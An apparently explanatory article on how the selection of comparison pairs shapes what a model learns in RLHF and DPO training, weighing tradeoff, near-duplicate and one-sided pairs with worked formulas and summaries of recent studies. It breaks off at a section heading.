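# How the choice of comparison pairs shapes the preferences a model learns

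## How a model learns from comparisons

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. It can then continue a passage, but it is often poor at answering a question. Developers then train it further, and one of their main methods uses comparisons. Each comparison consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label recording which one a person or another model judged better. This approach is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, although AI judges now supply many of the labels.

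Large numbers of these comparisons shape how helpful, cautious, frank or long-winded a model becomes. The choice of which pairs to send to labellers limits what the model can learn from the labels. If no pair contrasts a more informative response with a more cautious one, the model gets no direct evidence about which it should prefer. Researchers disagree about which pairs a model learns the most from.

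### Making and labelling a pair

Suppose a user writes, "I've felt well for months. Can I stop taking my sertraline?" Sertraline is an antidepressant. To turn the question into training data, developers run the model on it several times. The model assigns a probability to every possible response, and each run draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the responses differ. A labeller then compares two of them and picks the better one.

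Raters can often indicate how much better one response is, instead of only choosing A or B. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had five options, running from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Some of Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training commonly discards this detail and keeps only the winner. It also cautions that the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong or both right.

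Ten responses to the sertraline question make 45 possible pairs, and generating responses costs much less than paying people to label pairs. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) therefore propose generating a large pool of responses and paying for labels on only the most useful pairs, though identifying those pairs is the hard part.

Labellers compare responses, rather than giving each one a mark out of ten, mostly because people use marks unevenly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human judgements of clips one or two seconds long. They found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. In a version that used the tasks' true rewards instead of human judgements, learning from comparisons still worked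 much better than learning from scores on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

A more recent test used the same judges and items for both methods. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts, five for each of three categories, rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. The experts' rankings agreed more with comparisons than with ratings, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 versus 0.697 on a scale from 0 to 1. This agrees with the robotics result, although the study used paintings rather than chatbot responses.

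Comparisons also have drawbacks. They rank items without measuring how good each one is, and Zhao and colleagues needed the ratings to supply that scale. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) adds that biases towards a response's position or length are more likely to appear in comparisons than in single scores. Choices can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

### From choices to scores

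To learn from choices, developers need a rule connecting them to some measure of quality. Nearly all of them use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of a labeller preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

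The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When the two scores are equal, the gap between them is 0 and the labeller picks A 50% of the time. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises this to 73%, and a gap of 4 raises it to 98%. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these probabilities, because only differences enter the formula. Chess ratings work on the same principle.

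People don't fit this curve perfectly. Christiano and colleagues thought that labellers make mistakes at a constant rate, however much better one option is, so they assumed that one answer in ten was random. This lowers the 98% to about 93%.

A reward model is a network that learns to produce these scores. Developers typically take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust it until its scores fit the labels. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity, the loss:

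loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 if the reward model scores the two responses equally, 0.02 if it scores the preferred response higher by 4, and 4.02 if it scores the rejected response higher by 4. Training therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's, most strongly when the reward model ranks the two in the wrong order.

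Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a score that is a weighted sum of features. These might include how much a response explains and how strongly it urges caution. The loss then depends only on how the two responses differ in each feature, and whatever they share cancels out. If both replies about sertraline tell the user to see a doctor, the label provides no evidence about the value of that advice.

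### From scores to a trained model

The language model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. In the older method, developers use the reward model's scores in place of the labeller's judgments, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more probable. They also penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage, because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it was trained on. The number β sets the size of the penalty.

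Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the best policy under this penalty has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving that expression for r gives β times the logarithm of a ratio, the policy's probability over the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtract one response's score from the other's and the extra term disappears. What remains goes straight into the reward model's loss:

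loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

In this formula, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the reference model's probability for it. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. If β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. The implied chance of choosing the preferred response is then only 53%, so further training on this pair can still change the policy considerably.

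Each half of the expression acts as a score assigned by the policy rather than by a separate reward model. As with the reward model, a pair that these scores rank incorrectly changes the policy more than a pair they rank correctly. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so training can make the preferred response less probable along with the rejected one, a failure known as likelihood displacement.

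### Gaps and boundaries

The difference between two responses' scores is the reward gap. Most of the experimental papers call a pair easy when the gap is large and hard when it is small, but the gap depends on which model assigns the scores. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, describe a pair in which a reward model put a wrong answer ahead by 6.2 points, while the language model's own scores put the correct answer ahead by 5.5. *Less is More* (2025) likewise reports only a weak correlation between an outside reward model's gaps and the gaps in a trained model's own scores.

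Some apparent contradictions in this field arise because studies score pairs with different models. Huang and colleagues cite studies that improved models by choosing pairs with a large gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses, and another that did so by choosing pairs with a small gap between the trained model's own scores. Both results can hold, since the same pair can have a large gap in the reward model's scores and a small one in the trained model's.

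Each gap applies to one pair of responses to one prompt. The preference boundary is the set of cases, across many prompts, where a learned preference switches from one kind of response to another, for example from helping to declining. Similarly, in research on classifiers, *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines a decision boundary as the inputs for which at least two options tie for the highest probability. In the Bradley-Terry model, the boundary between two kinds of response is where the gap between them is zero, so each is equally likely to be preferred.

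The point at which a model's choice flips is simple to find when only one quantity varies. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) offers a model a fixed sum now or a larger sum after a fixed delay, then adjusts the larger sum in up to 20 steps, narrowing the range each time, to find the dollar amount at which the choice flips. By contrast, whether someone should hear how to come off an antidepressant depends on several things, including how long they have taken it, what happened the last time they stopped, and whether a doctor has already agreed.

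### Three pairs for one question

Here are three pairs of replies to the user who wants to stop taking sertraline.

| Kind of pair | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | "Don't stop suddenly. Talk to your doctor first about lowering the dose step by step." | "Don't stop all at once. Speak to your doctor first about reducing the dose gradually." |
| One-sided | "Don't stop suddenly, as that can cause dizziness and nausea. Ask your doctor about lowering the dose in steps." | "Yes. If you feel well you don't need it any more, so you can stop today." |
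| Tradeoff | "People usually lower the dose in steps over weeks or months, because stopping suddenly can cause dizziness, nausea and irritability. Low mood that returns later may be the depression coming back." | "Please don't change your dose until you've spoken to whoever prescribed it. The right plan depends on your history, and they can watch for any return of the depression." |

A label on the near-duplicate pair could reflect a preference in wording, or the labeller might have chosen arbitrarily because an answer was required. In the one-sided pair, Response A is truer, safer and more informative, so its label could teach a model that sound advice is better than false and dangerous advice. That is useful for a model that gets this wrong, but a capable model may already get it right.

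The tradeoff pair is different because each response has something the other lacks. Response A helps the user understand how stopping works, and perhaps gives them enough confidence to try it alone. Response B protects against that but leaves the user knowing less. A label could show which merit outweighs the other in this case, but not the labeller's reasons, which might have more to do with tone than with caution. It also wouldn't show at what point the labeller's preference would change. If the user had mentioned a hospital stay after stopping once before, a labeller who chose Response A might well choose Response B, and the change would occur somewhere between those two prompts.

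The word "hard" can describe both near-duplicate pairs, whose responses barely differ, and tradeoff pairs, whose responses have large differences that cancel out. Both kinds can have a reward gap close to zero, so an experiment that sorts pairs by gap alone will mix them together.

### Four positions

Four views compete over which pairs teach a model best:

- Pairs of plausible responses that trade one merit against another teach more about where a model should draw its lines than obvious good-versus-bad pairs do.
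- Pairs with a large difference in quality teach more, because their labels are more reliable and they give training a clearer direction.
- Random sampling is enough, a view that draws support from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), who found in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that active selection, which means choosing pairs by how much their labels should teach, brought negligible gains in win rate.
- What the responses differ on matters more than how close they are, which fits the observation by Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, that pairs built around one checkable instruction can beat pairs judged on quality.

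Part of the disagreement is over what "teach more" means. Many experiments count how often a trained model's responses beat those of an earlier version, and a model could improve on that count without getting any better at telling which users need caution. Another part is over whether people's split on a tradeoff pair is noise or evidence about where the boundary lies. A third question is whether closeness itself makes a pair more useful. In the analysis by Han and colleagues, the choice of pairs affects the final policy through how well the comparisons determine the parameters that matter for its performance, and a small gap does not guarantee that they determine those parameters well. Careful selection also may not be worth the effort when a capable model's random responses are already varied and mostly good.

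## The case for close comparisons

Suppose one reply about stopping sertraline explains more than another and is also more cautious. Anyone who values both qualities will prefer it, whichever they value more, so the label gives no evidence about how the labeller weighs one against the other. When one reply explains more and the other is more cautious, the choice depends on that weighing, so the label is evidence about it.

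The core argument for tradeoff pairs has a logical version, a statistical version and a version about how training works. The logical version is hard to dispute if its assumptions hold. The statistical version supports a narrower claim than "close pairs are best", and the training version is the weakest.

### What a label can rule out

Give each reply some points for explanation and some for caution, and suppose that its score is a weighted sum:

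score = w₁ × explanation + w₂ × caution

Both weights are positive, and their ratio, w₁/w₂, is the number of points of caution that one point of explanation is worth to the labeller. Suppose Response A leads by 2 points on explanation and Response B leads by 3 on caution. A consistent labeller picks A if the ratio is above 3/2 and B if it is below, so either choice rules out part of the range. If A leads on both merits, a consistent labeller picks A whatever the ratio is, so the label doesn't narrow the range.

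A few well-chosen tradeoff pairs can therefore locate the rate quickly. Suppose developers know only that it lies between 1/8 and 8, and that the labeller never makes a mistake. They can pick each pair so that the choice would switch in the middle of the remaining range (the geometric mean of its two ends, because rates are ratios). One possible run of answers looks like this:

| Question | Rate at which the choice switches | Labeller picks | Range that remains |
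|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | the fuller explanation | 1 to 8 |
| 2 | 2.83 | the more cautious reply | 1 to 2.83 |
| 3 | 1.68 | the fuller explanation | 1.68 to 2.83 |
| 4 | 2.18 | the more cautious reply | 1.68 to 2.18 |

The top of the range was 64 times the bottom at the start, and after four answers it is about 1.3 times the bottom. Even four thousand one-sided pairs would have left the range at 1/8 to 8.

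A pair that involves a tradeoff can still be useless for this purpose. If A's explanation is far better and B is only slightly more cautious, the choice might switch at a rate of 1/20. A is then preferred at every rate between 1/8 and 8, just as in a one-sided pair. A useful pair has its switching point within the range of rates not yet ruled out, so developers need a rough idea of where the boundary is before they can choose pairs that locate it precisely.

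The argument also depends on the model already treating explanation and caution as merits. A model that doesn't still needs one-sided pairs. The problem is also harder than an example with two merits suggests. With ten merits there are nine exchange rates to find, and nobody can produce a real reply on request with a lead of exactly 1.68. Liu, Shi and Sun add that comparisons can identify only those combinations of weights that change the difference between two scores. If every fuller explanation in the pool is also longer by a matching amount, no number of labels can distinguish a preference for explanation from a preference for length.

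### What one noisy label is worth

Real labellers sometimes choose differently on the same pair, so a label makes some exchange rates less likely without ruling any out. Fisher information measures how precisely data determine an unknown number, in this case the exchange rate. If each label carries information I about the exchange rate, an estimate from n labels has a standard error of about 1/√(nI).

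When the score is a weighted sum, fitting the Bradley-Terry model amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use this to write down the information in one label:

information = p(1 − p) × d dᵀ

Here d lists the feature differences, p is the chance that the labeller prefers Response A, and d dᵀ is the outer product of d with itself, a grid of every product of two entries of d. For a difference of (2, −2), the grid's rows are (4, −4) and (−4, 4). The factor p(1 − p) measures how uncertain the choice is. It is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5 and falls towards zero as the choice becomes predictable.

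The table compares three pairs for a hypothetical labeller whose true weights are 1 for both explanation and caution. "Total information" is p(1 − p) times the sum of the grid's diagonal entries, and the last column gives the part of that information about the relative size of the two weights.

| Pair | Difference (explanation, caution) | Reward gap under the true weights | p | Total information | About the relative weights |
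|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | (2, 2) | 4 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Tradeoff | (2, −2) | 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Near-duplicate | (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The tradeoff pair carries 14 times as much information as the one-sided pair and 400 times as much as the near-duplicate. With 100 labels on pairs like the tradeoff pair, the estimated difference between the two weights would have a standard error of 0.1. With 100 labels on near-duplicates, the standard error would be 2, which is too large to be useful when the weights themselves are 1. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 would take 40,000 near-duplicate labels, even though both kinds of pair have a gap of exactly zero.

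The one-sided pair still has some value. Its 0.14 is all information about the overall size of the weights, and the balanced tradeoff pair gives none about that. Overall size matters if the scores are later used to train a policy, because doubling every score moves the policy as far from the reference model as halving β would.

Shen and colleagues favour D-optimality, a rule that selects the batch of pairs whose summed information has the largest determinant. The determinant is zero if the batch leaves any combination of weights unmeasured. With the pairs in the table, putting all 100 labels on the tradeoff pair gives a determinant of 0, while splitting them evenly between the tradeoff pair and the one-sided pair gives about 707. So a rule built on Fisher information would not use every label on close calls.

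Shen and colleagues describe the ideal set of comparisons as one that combines a wide spread of features with "moderate reward differences". They compare an obvious pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. They tested eight selection rules, including one that picks the pairs nearest to 50–50 and one that picks the pairs with the largest gaps, on two datasets and three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two rules from classical experimental design, applied to the features in the reward model's last layer, gave the strongest and most stable results.

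### The best gap on a single scale

Closeness looks less attractive when the responses differ in only one respect. Suppose that replies vary along a single scale of quality, and that developers want to learn how much weight labellers put on it. Moving the two replies closer together makes the choice more uncertain, which raises p(1 − p), but it also shrinks the difference, which enters the formula squared. If the true weight is 1, the information about the weight is gap² × p(1 − p):

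| Gap | p | Information about the gap itself | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

The best gap is about 2.4, where the labeller picks the better reply 92% of the time. (Setting the derivative to zero gives gap × tanh(gap/2) = 2, and the solution is about 2.4.) A tie is the worst choice, and a gap of 4 is better than a gap of 1.

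The middle column shows why people so often conclude that ties are best. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) derives the standard result that one label carries the most information about the difference in reward when the choice is near 50–50. This result applies when the goal is to measure how much better one reply is than another. But a developer training a reward model wants weights that carry over to other replies, and two identical replies don't help with that, however uncertain the choice between them. The paper also shows that if a distracted labeller's choices respond half as strongly to the reward difference, the most that one label can reveal about that difference falls to a quarter of what it was.

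Tradeoff pairs avoid this dilemma. With two merits, the replies can differ widely on each and still come out even overall, so the difference can grow while the uncertainty stays at its maximum. Doubling the leads in the tradeoff pair from (2, −2) to (4, −4) raises its information from 2.0 to 8.0 and leaves the overall gap at zero.

The formula sets no upper limit on this, but not knowing the weights imposes one. If the true weights are 1.2 and 1 rather than 1 and 1, a difference of (4, −4) produces a gap of 0.8, so the choice is still close. A difference of (20, −20) produces a gap of 4, and the labeller's choice is again almost certain. Large, finely balanced tradeoffs are therefore best left until the weights are roughly known, as in the bisection.

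### Older versions of the idea

Market researchers faced the same problem long before anyone trained a chatbot. In a choice experiment, people choose between products that differ in features such as price and battery life, and researchers use those choices to infer how much people value each feature. Designers usually avoid dominated options, which are worse on some feature and better on none, because almost everyone rejects them. Some also aim for utility balance, which means offering options that are about equally attractive overall.

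Balance creates a circular problem, because the researcher has to know what people value to build questions that reveal it. *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model*, a preprint on marketing questionnaires, shows that the best set of comparisons changes substantially with the values the questionnaire is meant to discover. As a compromise, it proposes designs that perform well whatever those values turn out to be. Glickman and Jensen, in *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, approach the problem from sports and games, where an organiser usually knows something about the players before the tournament starts. They criticise the usual ways of using such knowledge to form pairs as ad hoc.

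Christiano and colleagues went a step further by letting the learning system choose which comparisons to ask about. They trained simulated robots from people's comparisons of short clips, fitting several reward models at once and asking about the pairs of clips on which those models disagreed most. Disagreement is a practical substitute for the switching point in the bisection, because if reward models that all fit the earlier labels predict different winners, the next label will contradict some of them.

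### Spending labels on near ties

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) make the most direct argument for comparing near ties. They aim to rank the two responses correctly in every pair in a pool, using as few labels as possible. The labels collected so far give an estimate of the gap between the two responses in each pair, with a margin of error. Once the range within that margin excludes zero, the pair's ranking is settled and more labels on it won't change the ranking.

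Standard design rules ignore this. One common rule picks the pair with the widest margin of error, even when nobody could doubt which response is ahead. Zhao and Jun's rule picks the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated gap|

Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 5, give or take 3, and another has an estimated gap of 0.5, give or take 1. The standard rule selects the first pair for labeling because its margin of error is larger. Zhao and Jun's rule subtracts the gap from the margin of error, which gives the first pair a score of −2 and the second a score of 0.5, so it selects the second pair, the near tie.

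Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can save many labels. Suppose there are 100 comparisons, and a label on one doesn't help with the others. The true gap is 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the last. The number of labels needed to settle a comparison grows roughly as 1/gap², so the near tie needs about 100 times as many as each of the others. If one unit is the number of labels an easy pair needs, a rule that spreads labels evenly has to give every pair about 100 units, or 10,000 in total. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labelling each easy pair once it is settled, so it needs only about 200.

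A more elaborate version of their method is provably close to the best possible. The main quantity in its label count is within a constant factor of a limit that no method can beat. That factor depends on the largest gap, and is about 7 if no gap exceeds 4.

This whole argument follows from the goal, which counts misranking a near tie as just as bad as misranking an easy pair, even though the near-tie mistake loses only a tenth as much by the labeller's own scores. Zhao and Jun defend this goal by arguing that a reward model should capture the finer rankings as well as pick a winner. The goal seems natural for locating a preference boundary, because the boundary is where the gap between two replies changes sign, but it could use most of the labelling budget on pairs where either reply would do if the aim is to improve the average reply.

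Their experiments used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset of human comparisons between an assistant's replies. They kept a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, fixed and trained only a final layer to score replies, adding 50 labels at a time and averaging results over 50 runs. The layer predicted which reply people had preferred more accurately when their rule chose the training pairs than when any of five alternatives did. These included random selection, D-optimality and uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps. D-optimality did well early and then stalled. Uncertainty sampling started slowly, presumably because early estimates of the gaps are too poor to show which pairs are close, but eventually almost caught up.

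They also used the trained reward models to choose the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the chosen replies, and the average scores were higher for Zhao and Jun's rule than for any of the alternatives. The advantage over D-optimality was small, and some of the error bars included zero.

Choosing comparisons only for closeness can work poorly, as a test on artificial data showed. The pool held 60 easy pairs, whose differences varied from pair to pair, and 40 hard pairs, which all differed slightly and in the same way. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the hard pairs, so the model learned a lot about one direction and little about the rest. It performed much worse than every other method, including random selection. The hard pairs were more like near-duplicates than tradeoff pairs. Zhao and Jun's full method did best because it weighs closeness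 against how much remains unknown.

Better rankings are also only an intermediate step, and Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model that developers train with it.

### A criterion with no term for closeness

Han and colleagues address that final step. They ask which pairs will lead DPO to the best policy, and their answer is a single number to minimize:

trace(I Σ⁻¹)

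The matrix Σ averages the outer products of the feature differences across the chosen pairs, so it shows which directions the comparisons cover. For simple linear models, a "direction" is a combination of weights, such as explanation minus caution. The matrix I shows how strongly the policy's behaviour depends on each direction. Because Σ is inverted, the number becomes large when the comparisons barely cover a direction that the policy depends on. With enough labels, the trained policy's shortfall from the best one is at most a constant times this number, divided by the number of labels. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no other training method could do much better with the same pairs.

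The pairs from the Fisher information table illustrate the criterion when β is 1 and the policy depends equally on the overall size of the weights and on their relative size. A dataset that is half one-sided pairs, (2, 2), and half tradeoff pairs, (2, −2), scores 0.5. Replacing the tradeoff pairs with near-duplicates, (0.1, −0.1), raises the score to 100.25, about 200 times worse, even though both kinds of pair have a gap of zero. A dataset with only one-sided pairs would fail completely because it contains no information about the relative weights.

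This result agrees with much of the case for tradeoff pairs, but it doesn't favor close pairs. The one-sided pair and the tradeoff pair count equally, despite gaps of 4 and 0, because their feature differences are the same size. The factor p(1 − p) would distinguish them, but in the proof Han and colleagues replace it with a constant, the smallest value it can take given a limit on how extreme the scores are. If gaps run from 0 to 4, the true factor varies 14-fold, and all of that variation is absorbed into the constants that separate the upper bound from the lower one. The theorem is therefore too coarse to show whether closeness matters.

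The experiments support choosing pairs by what they cover. In one artificial setting, with 12 features, 200 prompts and 16 candidate responses to each, the criterion reduced the policy's shortfall by 4–44% compared with Dope and by 58–61% compared with ActiveDPO. Dope, from *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024), also selects pairs by the spread of feature differences, so closeness can't explain the gain over it. ActiveDPO selects pairs using reward estimates from the current model. In this comparison, it had to choose all its pairs in one batch, without the new labels between rounds that would improve those estimates.

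In other artificial tests, a baseline close to ordinary practice did poorly. It drew pairs according to how likely the reference model was to produce each response. When a model strongly favours a few responses, this baseline keeps comparing those few, and in the simplest test, extra labels helped little.

Han and colleagues then trained real language models. In a test on film reviews with only 175 comparisons, their selections gave GPT-2-large a better balance between positive sentiment and staying close to the reference model. They also trained Pythia-2.8B on 50% or 60% of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's dataset. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, picked the model's replies over the dataset's chosen replies more often when the training pairs were selected by their criterion than when the same number were selected arbitrarily. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, and neither test compared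 the criterion with a rule that selects close pairs.

### How hard a pair pushes on the model

The remaining argument concerns the training step. For each pair, DPO raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it multiplies the change by

σ(−gap)

where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, in the policy's own scores. The multiplier is 0.5 at a gap of 0 and about 0.02 at a gap of 4. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect, so a dataset full of them wastes computation.

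This shows that a pair stops mattering once the policy has learned it, but not that close pairs teach the most. The multiplier keeps rising as the gap becomes negative, reaching 0.98 at −4, so the strongest push comes from pairs that the policy gets badly wrong. For near-duplicates, the multiplier is sizeable but the changes it multiplies almost cancel, because raising the probability of one response and lowering that of the other pull the model in opposite directions. When labellers are split 50–50 on a pair and the policy already scores the two responses equally, the labels push equally hard in each direction, so the average push is zero.

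The multiplier is also hard to use for choosing data in advance, because DPO usually starts with the policy identical to the reference model. At that point every gap in the policy's own scores is zero, so every pair has a multiplier of exactly 0.5. Differences between pairs appear only as training proceeds.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, avoid this problem by calculating the gaps with a separate model. They compare the probabilities of a preference-trained Llama 3 model with those of its earlier checkpoint and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They then use these pairs to train other models, a reward model built on Gemma 2 2B and a Tülu 3 policy with 8 billion parameters. The table compares the results with those from a random 10% and from all the data. Reward-model accuracy is measured on RewardBench, a set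 of comparisons with known answers. Win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o judges replies, and are adjusted for length.

| Dataset | Reward-model accuracy: smallest gaps / random / all data | Policy win rate: smallest gaps / random / all data |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% / 68.8% / 70.1% | 17.9% / 16.6% / 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9% / 71.9% / 78.1% | 20.6% / 19.6% / 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% / 70.2% / 73.9% | 18.4% / 17.5% / 18.4% |
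| RLHFlow | 75.2% / 73.9% / 75.6% | 19.9% / 18.6% / 18.7% |

Models trained on the selected pairs beat those trained on random pairs on all four datasets, by 1.3 to 4.0 points for reward models and about 1 point for policies. On three of the four, training on all the data still produced a more accurate reward model than training on the selected pairs. Selecting with a Gemma 2 or Tülu 3 model instead of Llama 3 made little difference on Skywork, so the benefit doesn't depend on using one particular model to select the pairs.

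On RewardBench's safety and hard-chat questions, reward models trained on small-gap pairs beat those trained on random pairs for every dataset. On safety, they also beat those trained on all the data. On reasoning questions, they did worse than models trained on random pairs for three of the four datasets. This is roughly what we would expect from the case for close comparisons if small-gap pairs mostly involve judgement calls rather than clear right and wrong answers, but Qi and colleagues did not check what kinds of pairs they had selected.

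Their method also selects some pairs that aren't close. It ranks pairs by the signed value of the gap, so it picks the pairs that the selector gets most badly wrong before any ties. Some of those will be cases where the selector has something to learn, and some will be mistakes by the labeller. The selected responses are also longer than average. Selecting the longest 10% of Skywork pairs recovered 1.1 of the 4.0 points gained over random selection, so length leaves most of the gain unexplained.

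A smaller gap doesn't always make a better pair, and other experiments have found that large gaps work better. A reward model trained on the 5% of SHP pairs with the smallest gaps reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the smallest 10% and 71.1% for the smallest 15%. There is no random 5% sample for comparison, so the drop could be due to too little data or to too many mislabelled pairs among those with the smallest gaps.

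## The case for large differences in quality

A common way to build comparison data is to sample several responses to each prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst for training, which gives the widest gap available. Supporters of wide gaps argue that labels on close pairs are often wrong, that training on close pairs can make DPO have the opposite of its intended effect, that small models can't learn fine distinctions, and that models can learn from the difference in quality itself. Experiments give some support to each argument, but they mostly measure general quality and include few tests of tradeoffs.

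### Errors in the labels

Labellers often disagree about close pairs, but the Bradley-Terry model allows for that, so with enough labels the disagreement does no harm. Additional errors, such as those made by a careless labeller or an AI judge with inaccurate scores, are what cause problems.

*Less is More* represents these errors as a random amount added to the true gap before the labeller chooses. Suppose the error adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. A true gap of 1 would lead labellers to choose the better response 73% of the time without the error, but only 61% of the time with it, and a reward model fitted to their choices would estimate the gap as only 0.45. It would estimate a true gap of 4 as 2.7. The error therefore shrinks the small gap by more than half and the large one by about a third.

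The proposed remedy is to train on pairs with large measured gaps, because an error is less likely to reverse the label on such a pair. The pairs with the largest measured gaps also tend to be those where the error happened to favour the winner. This inflates the weights and offsets the shrinkage, but nothing guarantees that the two biases are equal. Shrinkage may also matter less for the boundary where a preference switches than for the strength of the preference. If errors shrink the weights on explanation and caution by the same factor, the ratio between the weights stays the same, and so does the boundary.

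The method combines two gaps between the scores of a pair's responses, one from an outside reward model and one from a small DPO-trained model itself, and marks the pair down if either gap is small. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models trained on the top 10% of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs with ratings from a language model, scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, than models trained on the full dataset.

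*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu et al., 2025) makes a similar recommendation based on sampling error. Developers want a reward model with a low average loss over all the labels people might give, but they can only compute the loss on the labels they have. Lin and colleagues calculate the expected squared difference between these two losses and find that it is lower when the reward differences are larger and more consistent. Filtering the data for large, consistent differences produced more accurate reward models when they trained them from three open models, and it improved the results of RLHF. They also extended the theory and experiments to DPO.

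However, a loss that is easy to estimate may provide little information. If a reward model's scores are already right, the variance of its loss on one label is gap² × p(1 − p), the same expression used earlier to measure information about the weight on a single scale of quality. This expression peaks at a gap of 2.4. Beyond that, widening the gap reduces the variance of the loss and the information in the label by the same factor.

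These filters also rely on estimated gaps, which could be wrong. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail et al., ICLR 2026) avoids this problem by assuming access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth. It compares easy and hard pairs for training reward models, for DPO, and for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Easier pairs consistently worked better, especially for smaller models, and they still did when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute.

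This is some of the best evidence for using pairs with large differences in quality, because errors in measuring those differences can't explain it. But an oracle's single score for each response already fixes how every merit trades off against the others, and sorting pairs by these scores still mixes pairs where each response is better in some way with pairs where the responses are nearly identical.

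*Hard Examples Are All You Need* found that training on the hardest examples brought the largest gains, up to 47%, and training on the easiest brought the smallest. This need not contradict the GRPO result, because a hard example in that paper is a problem the starting model seldom solves. Such a problem can still yield one right answer and one wrong one, which is as wide a gap in quality as any. If the model always solves a problem, GRPO has nothing to compare.

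### Labels that mislead about one merit

A label can also be right about which response is better overall but misleading about the parts. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to pairs in which each response is better in some respects, whether or not they are close in overall quality. Suppose a prompt sets six requirements, A to F. One response meets A, B, C and D, and the other meets D, E and F. The first is preferred because it meets four requirements rather than three, but training on that label could teach the model not to meet E and F.

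They solve this by rewriting the prompt. If E requires fewer than 200 words and the winning response is longer, they change E to require at least 200. After they reverse both E and F, the winner meets all six requirements and the loser meets only D, so the winner's lead grows from one requirement to five. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters scored 67.1 on SysBench after this training and 62.5 after ordinary DPO. On Multi-IF, the scores were 69.2 and 66.7. Both benchmarks test whether a model follows several instructions over a long conversation.

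The new method also changed the loss and made two training pairs out of each pair of responses, so removing the mixed merits may not account for the whole gain. The task also favours the method, because a good response can meet all six requirements and the model has no real tradeoff to learn from the label. The merits are mixed only because of which responses the model happened to produce. In the sertraline example, by contrast, rewriting the question can't remove the conflict between explaining and urging caution.

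### How DPO can lower both responses

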